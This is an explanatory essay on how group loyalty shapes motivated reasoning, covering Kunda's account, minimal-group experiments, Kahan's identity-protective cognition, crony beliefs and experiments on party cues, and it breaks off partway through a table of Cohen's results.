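# Group identity and motivated reasoning: when loyalty overrides accuracy, and whether a rationalist identity helps

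## What motivated reasoning is and what counts as group identity

Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, often without the reasoner noticing. The wish can come from vanity, comfort or money. It can also come from belonging to a group, such as a party, a profession, a school of thought or a movement.

Suppose a town lowers the speed limit on its main roads and a year later publishes a report showing that collisions fell by 12 per cent. Maria, who belongs to a cycling campaign, reads it and concludes that the limit works. Tom, who belongs to a drivers' association, notices that the report covers a single year and no comparison towns, and concludes that it settles nothing. Both can give reasons, and Tom's are rather good. But if collisions had risen by 12 per cent, it is easy to imagine Maria complaining about the single year and Tom finding the figures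 clear enough. In that case their view of the method depends on whose side the result favours. (There is a more innocent possibility, which is that they started with different beliefs about how likely the limit was to work.)

### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

The standard account of how this happens comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Her paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) reviewed a large body of experiments and sorted the motives in them into accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach whatever conclusion is true, and directional goals, where a person wants to reach a conclusion they already prefer. Kunda applied the term "motivated reasoning" to both. Most researchers now use it only when the directional goal is stronger, according to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025). A person can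 have both goals at once. Tom, for example, may sincerely want to know whether the limit prevents injuries and also hope that it doesn't.

Kunda proposed that both goals affect which beliefs and rules of inference a person applies to a problem. Someone who wants to be accurate picks the ones that seem most appropriate, while someone who wants a particular answer picks the ones most likely to produce it.

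The evidence for accuracy goals was fairly strong. Experimenters gave subjects more reason to avoid mistakes without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling them that they would have to justify their judgements to other people. These subjects relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and their probability estimates stuck less closely to an initial number. In the experiments that varied the timing of this warning, it helped only if subjects received it before they saw the information.

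Wanting to be accurate did not always help, though. Urging people to be accurate did not reduce hindsight bias, the feeling that whatever happened was bound to happen. In one experiment, subjects who expected to justify themselves thought in more complex ways but reasoned worse, because they let uninformative details sway their predictions. Kunda argued that wanting to be right only helps people who know a better method, recognise it as better and can recall it when they need it.

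The most important part of the account is that people with directional goals still cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade "a dispassionate observer", and they reach the conclusion they want only if they succeed. To build it, they search memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion, and sometimes combine these into a new theory. If the case looks good enough, they feel entitled to the conclusion. They don't notice that they consulted only part of what they know, or that they might have argued the opposite if they had wanted to. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from two other psychologists.

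On this account, Tom really does know that one year of data is thin, and an unwelcome result brings that knowledge to mind when a welcome one might not have. If the report had covered ten years and fifty towns, he would have had far fewer reasons to doubt it and would more often have had to accept the result. So the account predicts more bias when the evidence is ambiguous than when it is overwhelming.

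Kunda suggested that a wish may influence a memory search only by determining which question people ask themselves. People who want to believe that the limit doesn't work ask "is it true that the limit doesn't work?" and then look for instances that fit, as people ordinarily do when testing an idea. They do this even when they have no preferred answer. When an experimenter asked some people whether they were extraverted and others whether they were introverted, the first group recalled more extraverted things about themselves and rated themselves as more extraverted.

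In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two ways to reduce people's tendency to judge research more harshly when it contradicts their views. Telling subjects to be objective and unbiased had no effect, but asking them what they would have thought of the same study if it had found the opposite eliminated the tendency. Maria and Tom could ask themselves the same question.

The Yale law professor Dan Kahan explains in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that goals can influence slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some research has found motivated reasoning among expert scientists.

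In 1990, Kunda acknowledged that the case for the mechanism was "by no means ironclad". Subjects listed more memories that fitted the self-image they currently wanted, and listed them faster, but no one could observe the memory search itself. Critics in the 1970s had also argued that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. On their account, people drew the flattering conclusion because their existing beliefs made it seem more plausible. Kunda granted that people might reach the conclusions they hope for and the ones they expect by the same process. The objection is still unresolved, and the interpretation of much of the later research on parties and evidence depends on it.

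### How little it takes to create a group preference

Kunda's account explains how a wish can affect reasoning, but not why belonging to a group should make anyone want traffic statistics to show a particular result. The usual starting point is social identity, the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) argue that people want to think well of themselves, and that their self-image depends partly on how their groups compare with others. People therefore have a reason to want their own group to come out ahead, even when nothing material is at stake.

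The theory grew out of experiments that Henri Tajfel and colleagues ran around 1970, now known as the minimal-group experiments. They aimed to create groups without any of the things that normally make people loyal. The first subjects, aged 14 and 15, guessed how many dots were on a screen or said whether they preferred an abstract painting by Paul Klee or one by Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then assigned each subject to a group at random, but told them privately that the assignment was based on their answers. The members of a group never met. Each subject then worked alone through a booklet, dividing money between pairs of other subjects identified only by code number and group. Subjects could not give any money to themselves.

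The subjects favoured their own group, though fairness influenced them too. When they had to choose between getting the most for their own group and getting the widest margin over the other one, the margin mattered more. In a hypothetical example, a subject might prefer giving 8 to a fellow member and 3 to an outsider over giving them 10 and 9, even though the fellow member would get less. The favouritism persisted in a later version in which the experimenters told the subjects that they had been assigned to groups at random.

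The subjects may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that few subjects had any idea of the hypothesis when questioned afterwards, and that those few did not always act on it. They added that if a mere hint can set off competition between groups but not cooperation, that needs explaining. This reply is reasonable but doesn't fully rule out the possibility. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's picture of human nature, points out that the set-up removes the grounds on which people normally share things, such as merit, need and past favours. Subjects may use the group label simply because it is the only information in the booklet.

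The basic result has still held up well. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas judge it relatively reliable in *Minimal Group Effect*, a chapter of an open textbook, though most of the samples were students in rich countries. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) ran the widest test so far in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*. They assigned 1,850 people to laboratory-made groups and had them choose repeatedly between a selfish and a generous split of money with another player. The odds of the generous choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other player belonged to the participant's own group. Favouritism appeared in every country, but its strength varied widely. These groups were a little more than minimal, however, because participants had first competed against a member of the other group for a bonus, a step Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup included to make the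 groups matter more.

What a group stands for also changes the size of the effect. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that Pechar and Kranton, in a meta-analysis of four decades of studies, found more discrimination when experimenters had primed subjects with loyalty or competition, and less when they had stressed equality.

Recent work has challenged the interpretation of Tajfel's result more than the result itself. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, ran seven preregistered experiments with over 1,400 people, who were not divided into groups. Participants chose between paintings, estimated numbers of dots or flipped a coin, then gave money to one other person, knowing only that person's result. On average they gave 43.1 per cent more to someone whose result matched their own. Some of what Tajfel's subjects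 did may therefore have been a response to similarity between two individuals, without any sense of belonging to a group. Similarity is unlikely to explain all of it, since Tajfel and Turner reported that explicitly random groups produced more discrimination than similarity did between people who shared no group. Why a matching coin flip matters is an open question, and the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) quotes Deschrijver calling any practical implications "highly speculative".

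All of these experiments measured how people share money, which is different from how they judge evidence. Dunham (2018) partly connects the two in *Mere Membership*, arguing that simply belonging to a group affects many aspects of learning and memory, starting early in childhood. It is therefore plausible that a group preference could affect the memory search Kunda described, though this doesn't show that Tom will misread a traffic report.

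### Three meanings of "identity"

Tom's tie to the drivers' association could be any of several things, and the word "identity" blurs them.

Group identity could mean plain membership. Someone who pays a motoring club's annual fee, perhaps for the breakdown cover, is a member in this sense. Subjects in the minimal-group experiments were given a membership and very little else.

Tom's group identity could be a label he applies to himself. If someone asks what he is, he says "a motorist", as others say "a socialist" or "a Bayesian". Tajfel and Turner thought their theory required this. They wrote that it is not enough for others to define people as a group; the members must also have come to see the membership as part of who they are.

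An identity can also be a belief that a person feels is part of who he is, whether or not a group or label goes with it. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is bad for the health. She may resist the news because she enjoys coffee, or also because drinking it is part of how she sees herself, even though she belongs to no group built around it. Hutmacher and colleagues think the key variable is probably how central a belief is to a person's self-concept. The more central it is, the more likely a challenge to it is to set off motivated reasoning. They allow for exceptions, since something similar happens in abstract learning tasks that have no bearing on the self.

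The differences matter for interpreting the research. It is much easier to ask people which party they support than to find out how much a given belief means to them, so a study may use party as a proxy for the belief. The proxy fails for some people, such as conservatives who strongly favour action on climate change. Their political orientation is a poor guide to which way any motivated reasoning about climate policy will run. The differences also matter for advice, because Tom can stop calling himself a motorist and still care just as much about the speed limit.

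### Protecting an identity, and two ways of being rational

Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's standing in a group or one's image of oneself as a member. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, describe it as reasoning biased to spare a person the social consequences of admitting error. Their description also includes people who defend the group's view in public while doubting it in private, but that is better treated separately. If Tom tells the association that the report is worthless while privately thinking it sound, he is being tactful or cowardly, but his reasoning is fine. He is engaging in identity-protective cognition in the strict sense only if he has convinced himself that the report is worthless.

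Whether this would be irrational of Tom depends on which kind of rationality is meant. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence. Instrumental rationality is acting in ways that serve one's goals. The two usually go together, because true beliefs are useful, but a false belief can sometimes serve a person's goals better. Hyland and Albarracin built a mathematical model of belief change on that possibility. In the model, a person weighs what a belief brings, including comfort and acceptance by others, against the effort of moving away from what they believed before. A false belief that keeps Tom his friends can then be worth holding, at least to Tom, and Kahan has argued that such a belief is often worthwhile for an ordinary citizen. A person can therefore be instrumentally rational and epistemically irrational in holding the same belief.

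The main question about group identity and motivated reasoning is when belonging to a group makes people's conclusions less accurate, and by how much. A further question is whether an identity built on accuracy helps. Some people with such an identity call themselves rationalists, a word that can mean anyone who aspires to reason well or, more narrowly, a member of the community around the website LessWrong. Kunda's review is somewhat encouraging, since it found that people who want to be accurate do avoid some errors, provided they know a better method and use it. But when Lord and colleagues told subjects to be objective, the subjects were no less biased. People who take pride in their objectivity also have a motive to conclude that they have already been objective.

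## Why agreeing with the group can pay more than being right

Dan Kahan's view that a false belief can be worth holding grew out of a dispute about why people disagree over risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had attributed these disagreements to the public's reliance on quick, intuitive judgement, and wanted to move decisions about risk to expert agencies. Kahan and three colleagues replied that this didn't explain who was disagreeing with whom. In a talk posted by the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, Kahan recalled their main point that over climate change, guns or nuclear power, one part of the public disagrees with another, not only with the experts. Careless thinking alone doesn't obviously explain why people's mistakes would line up with their values.

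Kahan's alternative is identity-protective cognition. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind it, then reports an experiment on how people read a table of figures about gun control.

### One citizen's opinion

Suppose that in Tom's town, cyclists say the lower speed limit prevents collisions, drivers deny it, and people infer from someone's answer which side they are on. What Tom believes makes almost no difference to the roads, because he is one voter, one customer and one voice among tens of thousands, but it matters to his friends in the drivers' association. Kahan and colleagues mention loss of trust, stigma and even lost economic opportunities as possible consequences of disagreeing with one's group. Tom is therefore better off attending to the evidence in whatever way leads to the association's view. He doesn't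 need to be clever to do this, since he only has to know what his friends think.

Maria and everyone else in the town have the same kind of incentive. If they all follow it, the town takes longer to find out whether the limit works, and any mistake hurts drivers and cyclists alike. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the science communications commons", by analogy with herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding one more cow. Noticing the problem doesn't solve it, because if Tom alone changes his mind, the policy stays the same and he still risks losing his friends.

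Kahan and colleagues stress that few questions of fact become badges of group membership. Americans don't split into political camps over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections or whether a common currency works better than barter. They argue that people generally accept what the best evidence supports on such questions, whatever their level of scientific knowledge. The theory therefore covers a small set of questions, and how a question enters that set needs a separate explanation.

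The size of the penalty for dissent is also uncertain. Kahan and colleagues write that it "could be devastating", but Hyland and Albarracin cite studies in which American partisans expected more backlash from their own side than they met. The average gap was about 0.87 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. Hyland and Albarracin add that people worried less after thinking about their past loyalty to the group. If Tom's fear is exaggerated, it can still push him towards the association's view as effectively as a justified fear would, but conforming does less for him than Kahan's argument suggests.

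### The payoff as a formula

The argument fits into a short formula:

U(b) = S(b) − pL(b)

U(b) is what a person gains overall from holding belief b. S(b) is its social value, meaning the friendship, trust and standing that come with it. L(b) is what the person loses if b is wrong and decides the outcome, and p is the chance that the person's belief decides the outcome.

Suppose the limit prevents injuries and the town holds a referendum on whether to keep it. The association's goodwill is worth £500 to Tom. Scrapping the limit would cost him £10,000, counting the added danger to him and his family, and his vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the result.

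Now suppose Tom has a serious infection, and his friends distrust antibiotics and recommend a herbal remedy. Their goodwill is again worth £500 to him, and the wrong treatment would again cost him £10,000. This time his belief almost certainly decides which treatment he gets, though a doctor or relative might overrule him, so p is 0.95.

| Tom's decision | S | p | L | pL | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
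| Voting on the speed limit | £500 | 0.00001 | £10,000 | £0.10 | £499.90 |
| Choosing a treatment | £500 | 0.95 | £10,000 | £9,500 | −£9,000 |

If the accurate belief brings him neither goodwill nor loss, its payoff is zero in both cases. Tom gains by agreeing with his friends about the speed limit but loses heavily by agreeing with them about the antibiotics. Agreeing changes from a gain to a loss when pL equals S, which with these figures happens when p is 5 per cent.

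However, Tom can see that £9,500 is at stake only if he already has some idea that antibiotics work. If he sincerely shares his friends' distrust, he sees no loss and takes the herbs. Murphy (2016), in *The willingness-to-pay for Caplanian irrationality*, argues that people do hold irrational beliefs even at a real personal loss, and gives the failure to vaccinate children as an example. But parents who refuse a vaccine may simply think it dangerous, in which case they aren't knowingly accepting a loss. The formula describes which belief would serve Tom best, but predicting that he will hold it requires a further claim about his mind.

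### Pleasure, reputation and cronyism

In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, the economist Bryan Caplan explicitly assumes that people have, on some level, a realistic sense of how much a comforting belief will harm them, and that they indulge in it when the harm is small. He calls this rational irrationality. A surgeon might like to think that he operates just as safely when drunk, but the lawsuits would be expensive, so he doesn't let himself think it. The same surgeon can vote based on any bad economic argument he likes, with little consequence to himself.

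His numerical example has the same form as the formula above. Suppose a protectionist trade policy leaves each voter $1,000 worse off, but believing in it gives each voter $10 worth of satisfaction. A voter gains from the belief as long as −$1,000p + $10 is greater than zero, which means that p, the voter's chance of deciding the election, is below 1 per cent. If all the voters are alike, they all vote for protection and each ends up $990 worse off.

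Caplan thought that ignorance alone could not explain what voters believe. Ignorant guesses should scatter in both directions and roughly cancel out. Yet in a survey he cites in his essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, 41 per cent of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest areas of the federal budget, and only 14 per cent named Social Security, the state pension programme. Ignorance should also make people tentative, but many people who know very little about immigration or trade are certain of their views and get angry when contradicted. Caplan's explanation is that some beliefs are pleasant to hold. For example, blaming foreigners for economic troubles feels better than blaming oneself.

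The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman was not persuaded. His *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) describes a conference where economists wondered why Scandinavian countries kept giving foreign aid when the development economist Peter Bauer had argued that it was disastrous. They suggested various discreditable motives. Friedman asked whether anyone had translated Bauer into Swedish. He argues that most voters have never come across the economists' arguments, which are also counterintuitive, so voters can all err in the same direction without wanting to. This is a good reply to anyone who infers a motive from a shared mistake, but it does less to explain the anger.

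The philosopher Daniel Williams thinks the reward for agreeing with the group comes mainly from other people. His paper *Socially adaptive belief* defends the hypothesis that people sometimes form beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to reward them, and treats identity-protective cognition as one case among several. In Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), he describes two main ways a belief can bring social rewards. People may benefit from spreading it, as with a flattering view of themselves or a hostile view of a rival group, or holding it may signal their qualities and loyalties. Williams thinks an older tradition in psychology, which held that people deceive themselves to protect their own feelings, is largely mistaken.

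Kevin Simler's 2016 essay *Crony Beliefs*, published on Melting Asphalt, makes a similar point by comparing beliefs to employees. A firm normally hires people who can do the work, but in a corrupt town it may also hire the mayor's nephew to keep the mayor friendly, and put up with the nephew's mistakes. In the same way, we keep what Simler calls merit beliefs because they guide action well, and crony beliefs because they make a good impression on others. Either kind can be true, and many beliefs serve both purposes.

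Simler tells his readers that their opinion about climate change is a crony belief, whatever that opinion is, because hardly anyone can act on it in a way that benefits them only if they are right. A LessWrong reader commenting on *crony beliefs* objected that anyone can bet on future temperatures. That is true, and a bet would give a person a stake in being right, but few people make one. Simler counts reluctance to bet as a sign of a crony belief, along with overconfidence and anger at criticism.

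Caplan and Simler differ most clearly about a person living alone. In Caplan's account, a hermit could still enjoy a comforting belief. Simler thinks a species as intelligent as humans but with no social life would make only small, random mistakes that it could easily correct. He admits he has little confidence in the broader claim behind this, that social incentives cause all of people's biggest errors.

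It is also unclear whether evolution would have produced minds that work this way. McKay and Dennett, in *The evolution of misbelief* (2009), looked for false beliefs that natural selection might have favoured directly, rather than as by-products, and accepted only positive illusions, such as an inflated opinion of oneself. Marczyk (2017), in *Why would we expect the mind to work that way?*, also expects minds to be mostly accurate, but allows limited exceptions for beliefs that people advertise to others. A belief that signals loyalty could be one of these exceptions, or a by-product of a general wish to be liked.

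### Why a loyalty test might have to be hard to pass

In the example so far, Tom's group happens to hold a view and rewards people who share it. A stronger argument is that groups have a reason to prefer views that are hard to believe.

Suppose a movement wants to tell its committed members from its hangers-on. It could ask whether they accept a strange claim in its founder's writings. If 60 per cent of committed members accept the claim and only 2 per cent of hangers-on do, a committed member is 30 times as likely to accept it as a hanger-on. The claim works as a test because the evidence for it is poor. If the evidence were good, the hangers-on would accept it too, just as everyone accepts that the sun is hot.

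In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, Williams proposes that groups often embrace beliefs that outsiders find absurd so that members can signal commitment. Members face ridicule for these beliefs, which also makes it harder for them to leave and join another group. If they really believe the claim, they also give up following the evidence on that subject, so a group can demand a sacrifice of epistemic rationality much as it might demand money or time. Williams presents this as a hypothesis and derives predictions that could distinguish it from other explanations.

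The best-developed work on such sacrifices concerns churches. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) asked why religious groups with strange rules and burdensome prohibitions do so well. His model treats a religion as a club whose members get more out of it when others take part more. Such a club attracts free riders, who enjoy the benefits but contribute little.

A costly rule can keep free riders out. Suppose a congregation is worth £300 a month to a keen member and £100 to someone who comes to the suppers but never washes up. A conspicuous style of dress that costs everyone £150 a month in inconvenience and stares leaves the keen member £150 ahead and the free rider £50 behind, so the free rider stays away. The remaining members all contribute, so the congregation may become worth more than £300 to each of them. Everyone in the model is perfectly rational, and nobody has a special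 religious motive. Iannaccone used the same model to explain sacrifice in nonreligious groups.

Researchers reproduced the effect without religion in an experiment they described for Oxford University Press (2013). To rule out other explanations of demanding groups, such as indoctrination, coercion or unusual tastes, they removed ideology and close personal contact. Players could choose to join groups whose members earned less on their private investments. Free riders tended to refuse, and the lower private return gave those who joined a reason to put more into the group.

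This is good evidence that a pointless sacrifice can help a group, but much weaker evidence that absurd beliefs can. Other people can see what a member wears or eats, but they know her beliefs only from what she says. The experiment worked without any shared beliefs, so a group can screen its members without strange doctrines. And outsiders penalize someone who professes an absurd claim just as much whether or not she believes it.

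### Whether identity beliefs are a separate kind

Several philosophers, including Westra in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* (2023), have suggested that beliefs that serve as badges of group identity might be a different kind of mental state from ordinary beliefs. On this view, these "symbolic" beliefs express who the believer is rather than represent facts, so they should respond less to evidence than ordinary beliefs do. Meyer and Knobe tested the idea in *Dimensions of Identity-Representing Belief* (2025) by asking people about their own beliefs.

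They ran three online studies and analysed answers from 189, 295 and 287 people. Each participant named a belief and rated it on several scales, including how important it was, how much it was part of who they were, how much it mattered to their reputation and how hard it was to imagine thinking otherwise. Another scale measured how insensitive the belief was to evidence. If symbolic beliefs are a distinct kind, all these ratings should rise and fall together, and beliefs should form two clusters.

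Most of the ratings were correlated. Beliefs that mattered to people's identity also tended to matter to their reputation, and people were more likely to introduce them with "I believe" than with "I think". Insensitivity to evidence was the exception. In the first study, participants who had named an important belief rated it slightly less sensitive to evidence than those who had named an unimportant one, but the difference was significant only when Meyer and Knobe included people they had planned to exclude. In the later studies, insensitivity to evidence was not part of the identity dimension. The third study added seven questions about whether a belief was a matter of fact or of personal feeling, and insensitivity to evidence grouped with those questions. The correlation between this "subjectivity" dimension and the identity dimension was 0.08, which was not distinguishable from zero.

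Meyer and Knobe also found no sign of two clusters. They conclude that beliefs vary by degrees along two independent dimensions: how subjective they are and how much they are part of a person's identity. One participant's belief that global warming is human-caused rated high on identity, though the participant presumably also considered it a plain fact. Another participant's belief that silver is more beautiful than gold was subjective but not a large part of their identity.

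These results count against a separate kind of belief, but they are weaker evidence against Kahan's theory, because participants rated their own openness to evidence. On Kunda's account, someone protecting an identity would sincerely feel open-minded. Meyer and Knobe acknowledge that people may be unaware or biased when they answer this question. Tom could rate his view of the speed limit as entirely open to evidence and still read the next report selectively.

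### Whether people can believe for a reward

If someone offered Tom £500 to believe that his town has no roads, he wouldn't be able to earn it. Philosophy Talk's *What are Crony Beliefs?* raises the general question for Simler's theory of whether anyone can form a belief because they want to have it. Many philosophers hold that belief by its nature aims at truth, which would seem to rule out adopting a belief for other purposes.

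The usual answer is that nobody has to choose the belief itself. Tom only has to read unwelcome reports more critically than welcome ones, which he can do without deciding to. But if so, Kunda's limit applies, and he can reach the association's view only if he can build a passable case for it. This is a problem for the loyalty-test argument, because the harder a claim is to believe, the better it would work as a test, but the fewer members could sincerely pass. Groups can partly get round this because, as Williams points out, they reward people who justify what everyone wants to believe. Tom may then find a ready-made case in the association's newsletter and not have to invent his own.

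People may not weigh rewards at all. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model people as completing familiar patterns, much as a large language model does, by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this. On this account, Tom doubts the report because members of drivers' associations doubt such reports. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but argue that pattern completion explains the effects more simply. Both accounts predict that Tom will agree with his friends, so his agreement is not evidence that he is weighing rewards.

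A harder problem is that Tom could just pretend to agree. He would then get the social value S without risking pL, and would only have to bear the strain of pretending, c. Sincere belief is better for him than pretence only when pL is smaller than c. For the speed limit, pL is 10 pence, so even a slight dislike of lying to his friends is enough to make sincere belief better. For the antibiotics, pL is £9,500, so Tom would do far better to take them while telling his friends he believes in the herbs.

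Simler reaches a similar conclusion in Melting Asphalt's *Evidence for epistemic cronyism*. A lie is good enough for a small, single occasion, but believing is easier than keeping up a complicated story for years in front of several attentive audiences. Believing is a bad idea when acting on the belief would be dangerous. Someone with a treacherous colleague, for instance, should smile at him without believing he is nice.

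People who profess strange things don't necessarily believe them. In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, Levy discusses people who report that the Earth is flat or that senior Democrats abuse kidnapped children, and argues that some of these reports are insincere. Kahan's theory, strictly understood, applies only to sincere reports, and the payoff for professing a claim can't show whether someone believes it.

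### Groups that punish mistakes

The formula also makes it easy to forget that S depends on the group. A betting syndicate soon tires of a member whose tips lose money, however loyal he is. In a group like that, people earn standing partly by being right.

Even the drivers' association may sometimes care about accuracy. Suppose Tom tells a public meeting that the limit has failed, and an official produces ten years of figures showing that it worked. His friends may well blame him for embarrassing them. If he values the standing he would lose at £2,000, a 25 per cent chance of exposure cancels the £500 he gets for agreeing with them. Exposure is much less likely when the evidence is ambiguous and everyone in the room is on the same side. Kunda's account also predicts the most bias when the evidence is ambiguous.

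Simler ends his essay by suggesting that other people are the best remedy for the errors they cause. People whose peers judged them only on accuracy would have no social reason to believe anything false. He offers LessWrong as an example of a community whose members have agreed to judge each other for accuracy, "or at least for behaving in ways that correlate with accuracy". That qualification matters because members can see how carefully someone argues long before they can find out whether he was right.

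## What party and group labels do to people's judgements

People can hold a socially rewarded belief for other reasons. To test whether loyalty changes people's judgements, researchers usually show everyone the same film, argument or policy, vary the group label attached to it, and compare the answers. The labels affect judgements in all three cases, but people also take in more unwelcome information than the best-known experiments suggest.

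### What people see

In November 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth in an unusually rough game of American football. Princeton's star quarterback left with a broken nose and concussion, a Dartmouth player later broke a leg, and each side accused the other of playing dirty. Two psychologists, Albert Hastorf of Dartmouth and Hadley Cantril of Princeton, then showed a film of the game to about 50 students at each college and asked them to note every infraction. According to Rauner Library's *No Such "Thing" as a "Game"* (2024), an account from Dartmouth's archives, Dartmouth students saw an average of about four infractions by each team, while Princeton students saw about four by their own team and nearly ten by Dartmouth.

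The archive also holds a telegram from a Dartmouth alumnus in Denver who had watched a copy of the film. He could not find the infractions he had heard about, wrongly assumed that someone had cut them out, and asked the college to send the missing part.

Hastorf and Cantril's classic 1954 study is weak evidence about the effects of loyalty. Students were not randomly assigned to Dartmouth or Princeton, and they had probably read different accounts of the game before they saw the film. There was also no neutral count of the infractions. Dartmouth may really have committed ten, so the averages don't show which students were closer to the truth.

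A better design keeps the film the same and changes what people believe about it. In *'They Saw a Protest'*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) asked about 200 American adults to act as jurors in a case where protesters were suing the police for breaking up their demonstration. Everyone watched the same video, but the researchers told half of them that the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic, and the other half that they were outside a campus recruitment centre, opposing the US military's ban on openly gay and lesbian members. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's blog, the team cut the video from 90 minutes of film of a different demonstration, and checked with judges and lawyers that viewers would believe either story.

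This experiment grouped people by their values, not by membership in any organization. A questionnaire measured whether they preferred hierarchy or equality, and whether they put the individual or the community first. The table gives the percentage of each group who said the protesters had blocked pedestrians.

| Viewers' outlook | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
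|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical and communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Egalitarian and individualist | 76% | 45% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian and communitarian | 56% | 35% |

The roughly 200 participants were split into eight subgroups, so each percentage comes from only about 25 people and its exact size is unreliable. The pattern is still striking because participants were randomly assigned, so it can't be explained by different histories between the two halves of a group.

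It is less clear that these people saw different things. "Blocking" is vague, so two people who agree that a pedestrian had to step around a protester could disagree about whether that counts. Answers about whether protesters had screamed in pedestrians' faces followed a similar pattern, and vagueness explains those less well. Some people may also have said what helped their side without believing it, a problem that affects most experiments in this area.

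Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe*, showed 1,350 Americans a police chase video that the US Supreme Court had considered decisive. A majority agreed with the Court, but cultural groups were sharply divided. Video may be no better than a written account at settling such disputes. In *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization*, participants either watched a clash between an officer and a citizen or read about it. Their earlier attitudes to the police influenced their judgements about equally in both cases.

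### Which arguments people accept

People can interpret an argument more freely than a film, since they can always look for a flaw in it. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied how people use that freedom. They ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action (giving some preference to disadvantaged groups in hiring or admissions), with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. The arguments came from campaigning organisations and the party platforms.

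The students first reported their own views. In one task, they rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. Taber and Lodge repeatedly asked them to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students. In Kunda's review, such a warning often reduced errors. The students still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. The difference was large among those who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue, with little or none among those who knew least or felt least strongly.

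The computer also secretly timed how long students spent on each argument. On average they took only a second or two longer over arguments they disagreed with, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Knowledgeable students and committed students took 4 to 7 seconds longer, or 25 to 50 per cent. In the second experiment, the students wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. Opposing arguments prompted more thoughts, and nearly all of these were attacks on the argument, much like Tom's observation that the traffic report covered only a single year. The students mostly left arguments they agreed with unchallenged.

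In another task, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled only by its source, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns. The most knowledgeable students chose sources on their own side 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, opened about six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

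The most alarming result was polarization. Taber and Lodge used six questions to measure each student's position before and after the tasks, then calculated how initial differences between students carried over to the second measurement. A slope of 1 would mean that the differences stayed the same size, and a slope above 1 would mean that they grew. For the most knowledgeable third of the students who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27. If two of these students started 0.40 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, then after reading the same balanced set of arguments they would, on average, have ended about 0.51 apart.

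Later studies have reproduced some of these findings better than others. Taber and two colleagues ran a similar experiment on eight issues, some of them local, and again found that people argued against what they disagreed with. Polarization is much harder to reproduce. The most cited evidence for it was a 1979 study of the death penalty by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, but they had only asked people whether their views had become more extreme. Taber and Lodge acknowledge that many researchers who measured attitudes before and after had found no polarization, and attribute this to tepid arguments and crude scales. Their own result comes from subgroups of about 40 students, and later experiments with far larger samples have not supported it.

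Taber and Lodge also concede that people can reasonably give a well-considered opinion more weight than a campaigner's leaflet, in which case "skepticism" would be a fairer word than "bias". Their experiments can't distinguish the two very well.

Professional training may reduce the effect of group loyalties on judgement. In Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues' *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, 253 sitting judges were as divided along cultural lines as 800 members of the public over issues such as climate change and legalising marijuana. But when both groups decided how an ambiguous law applied to a case, the public's answers followed their cultural values and the judges' did not. The judges had been trained in a method for this particular kind of problem, which fits Kunda's view that wanting to be accurate helps people who know a better method.

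### Which policies people support

The best-known experiments on party labels are in Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003), which gave American students a newspaper report of an invented welfare scheme. One version was more generous than any real scheme in the country. It paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, along with food stamps, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. The other was harsher than any real scheme, paying $250 a month and stopping for good after 18 months.

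The first experiment used 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, chosen for their strong views. Each student read about either a generous or a harsh version of the scheme, and was told either that 95 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported it, or the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the scheme an average of 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Which version the students read made no overall difference to which side liked the scheme.

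Cohen then checked what students would think without a party label. The second experiment tested 54 liberals, and the third tested 31 conservatives, who saw both versions side by side.

| Students | Scheme | Support with no party named | Support with a party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Generous | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans in favour) |
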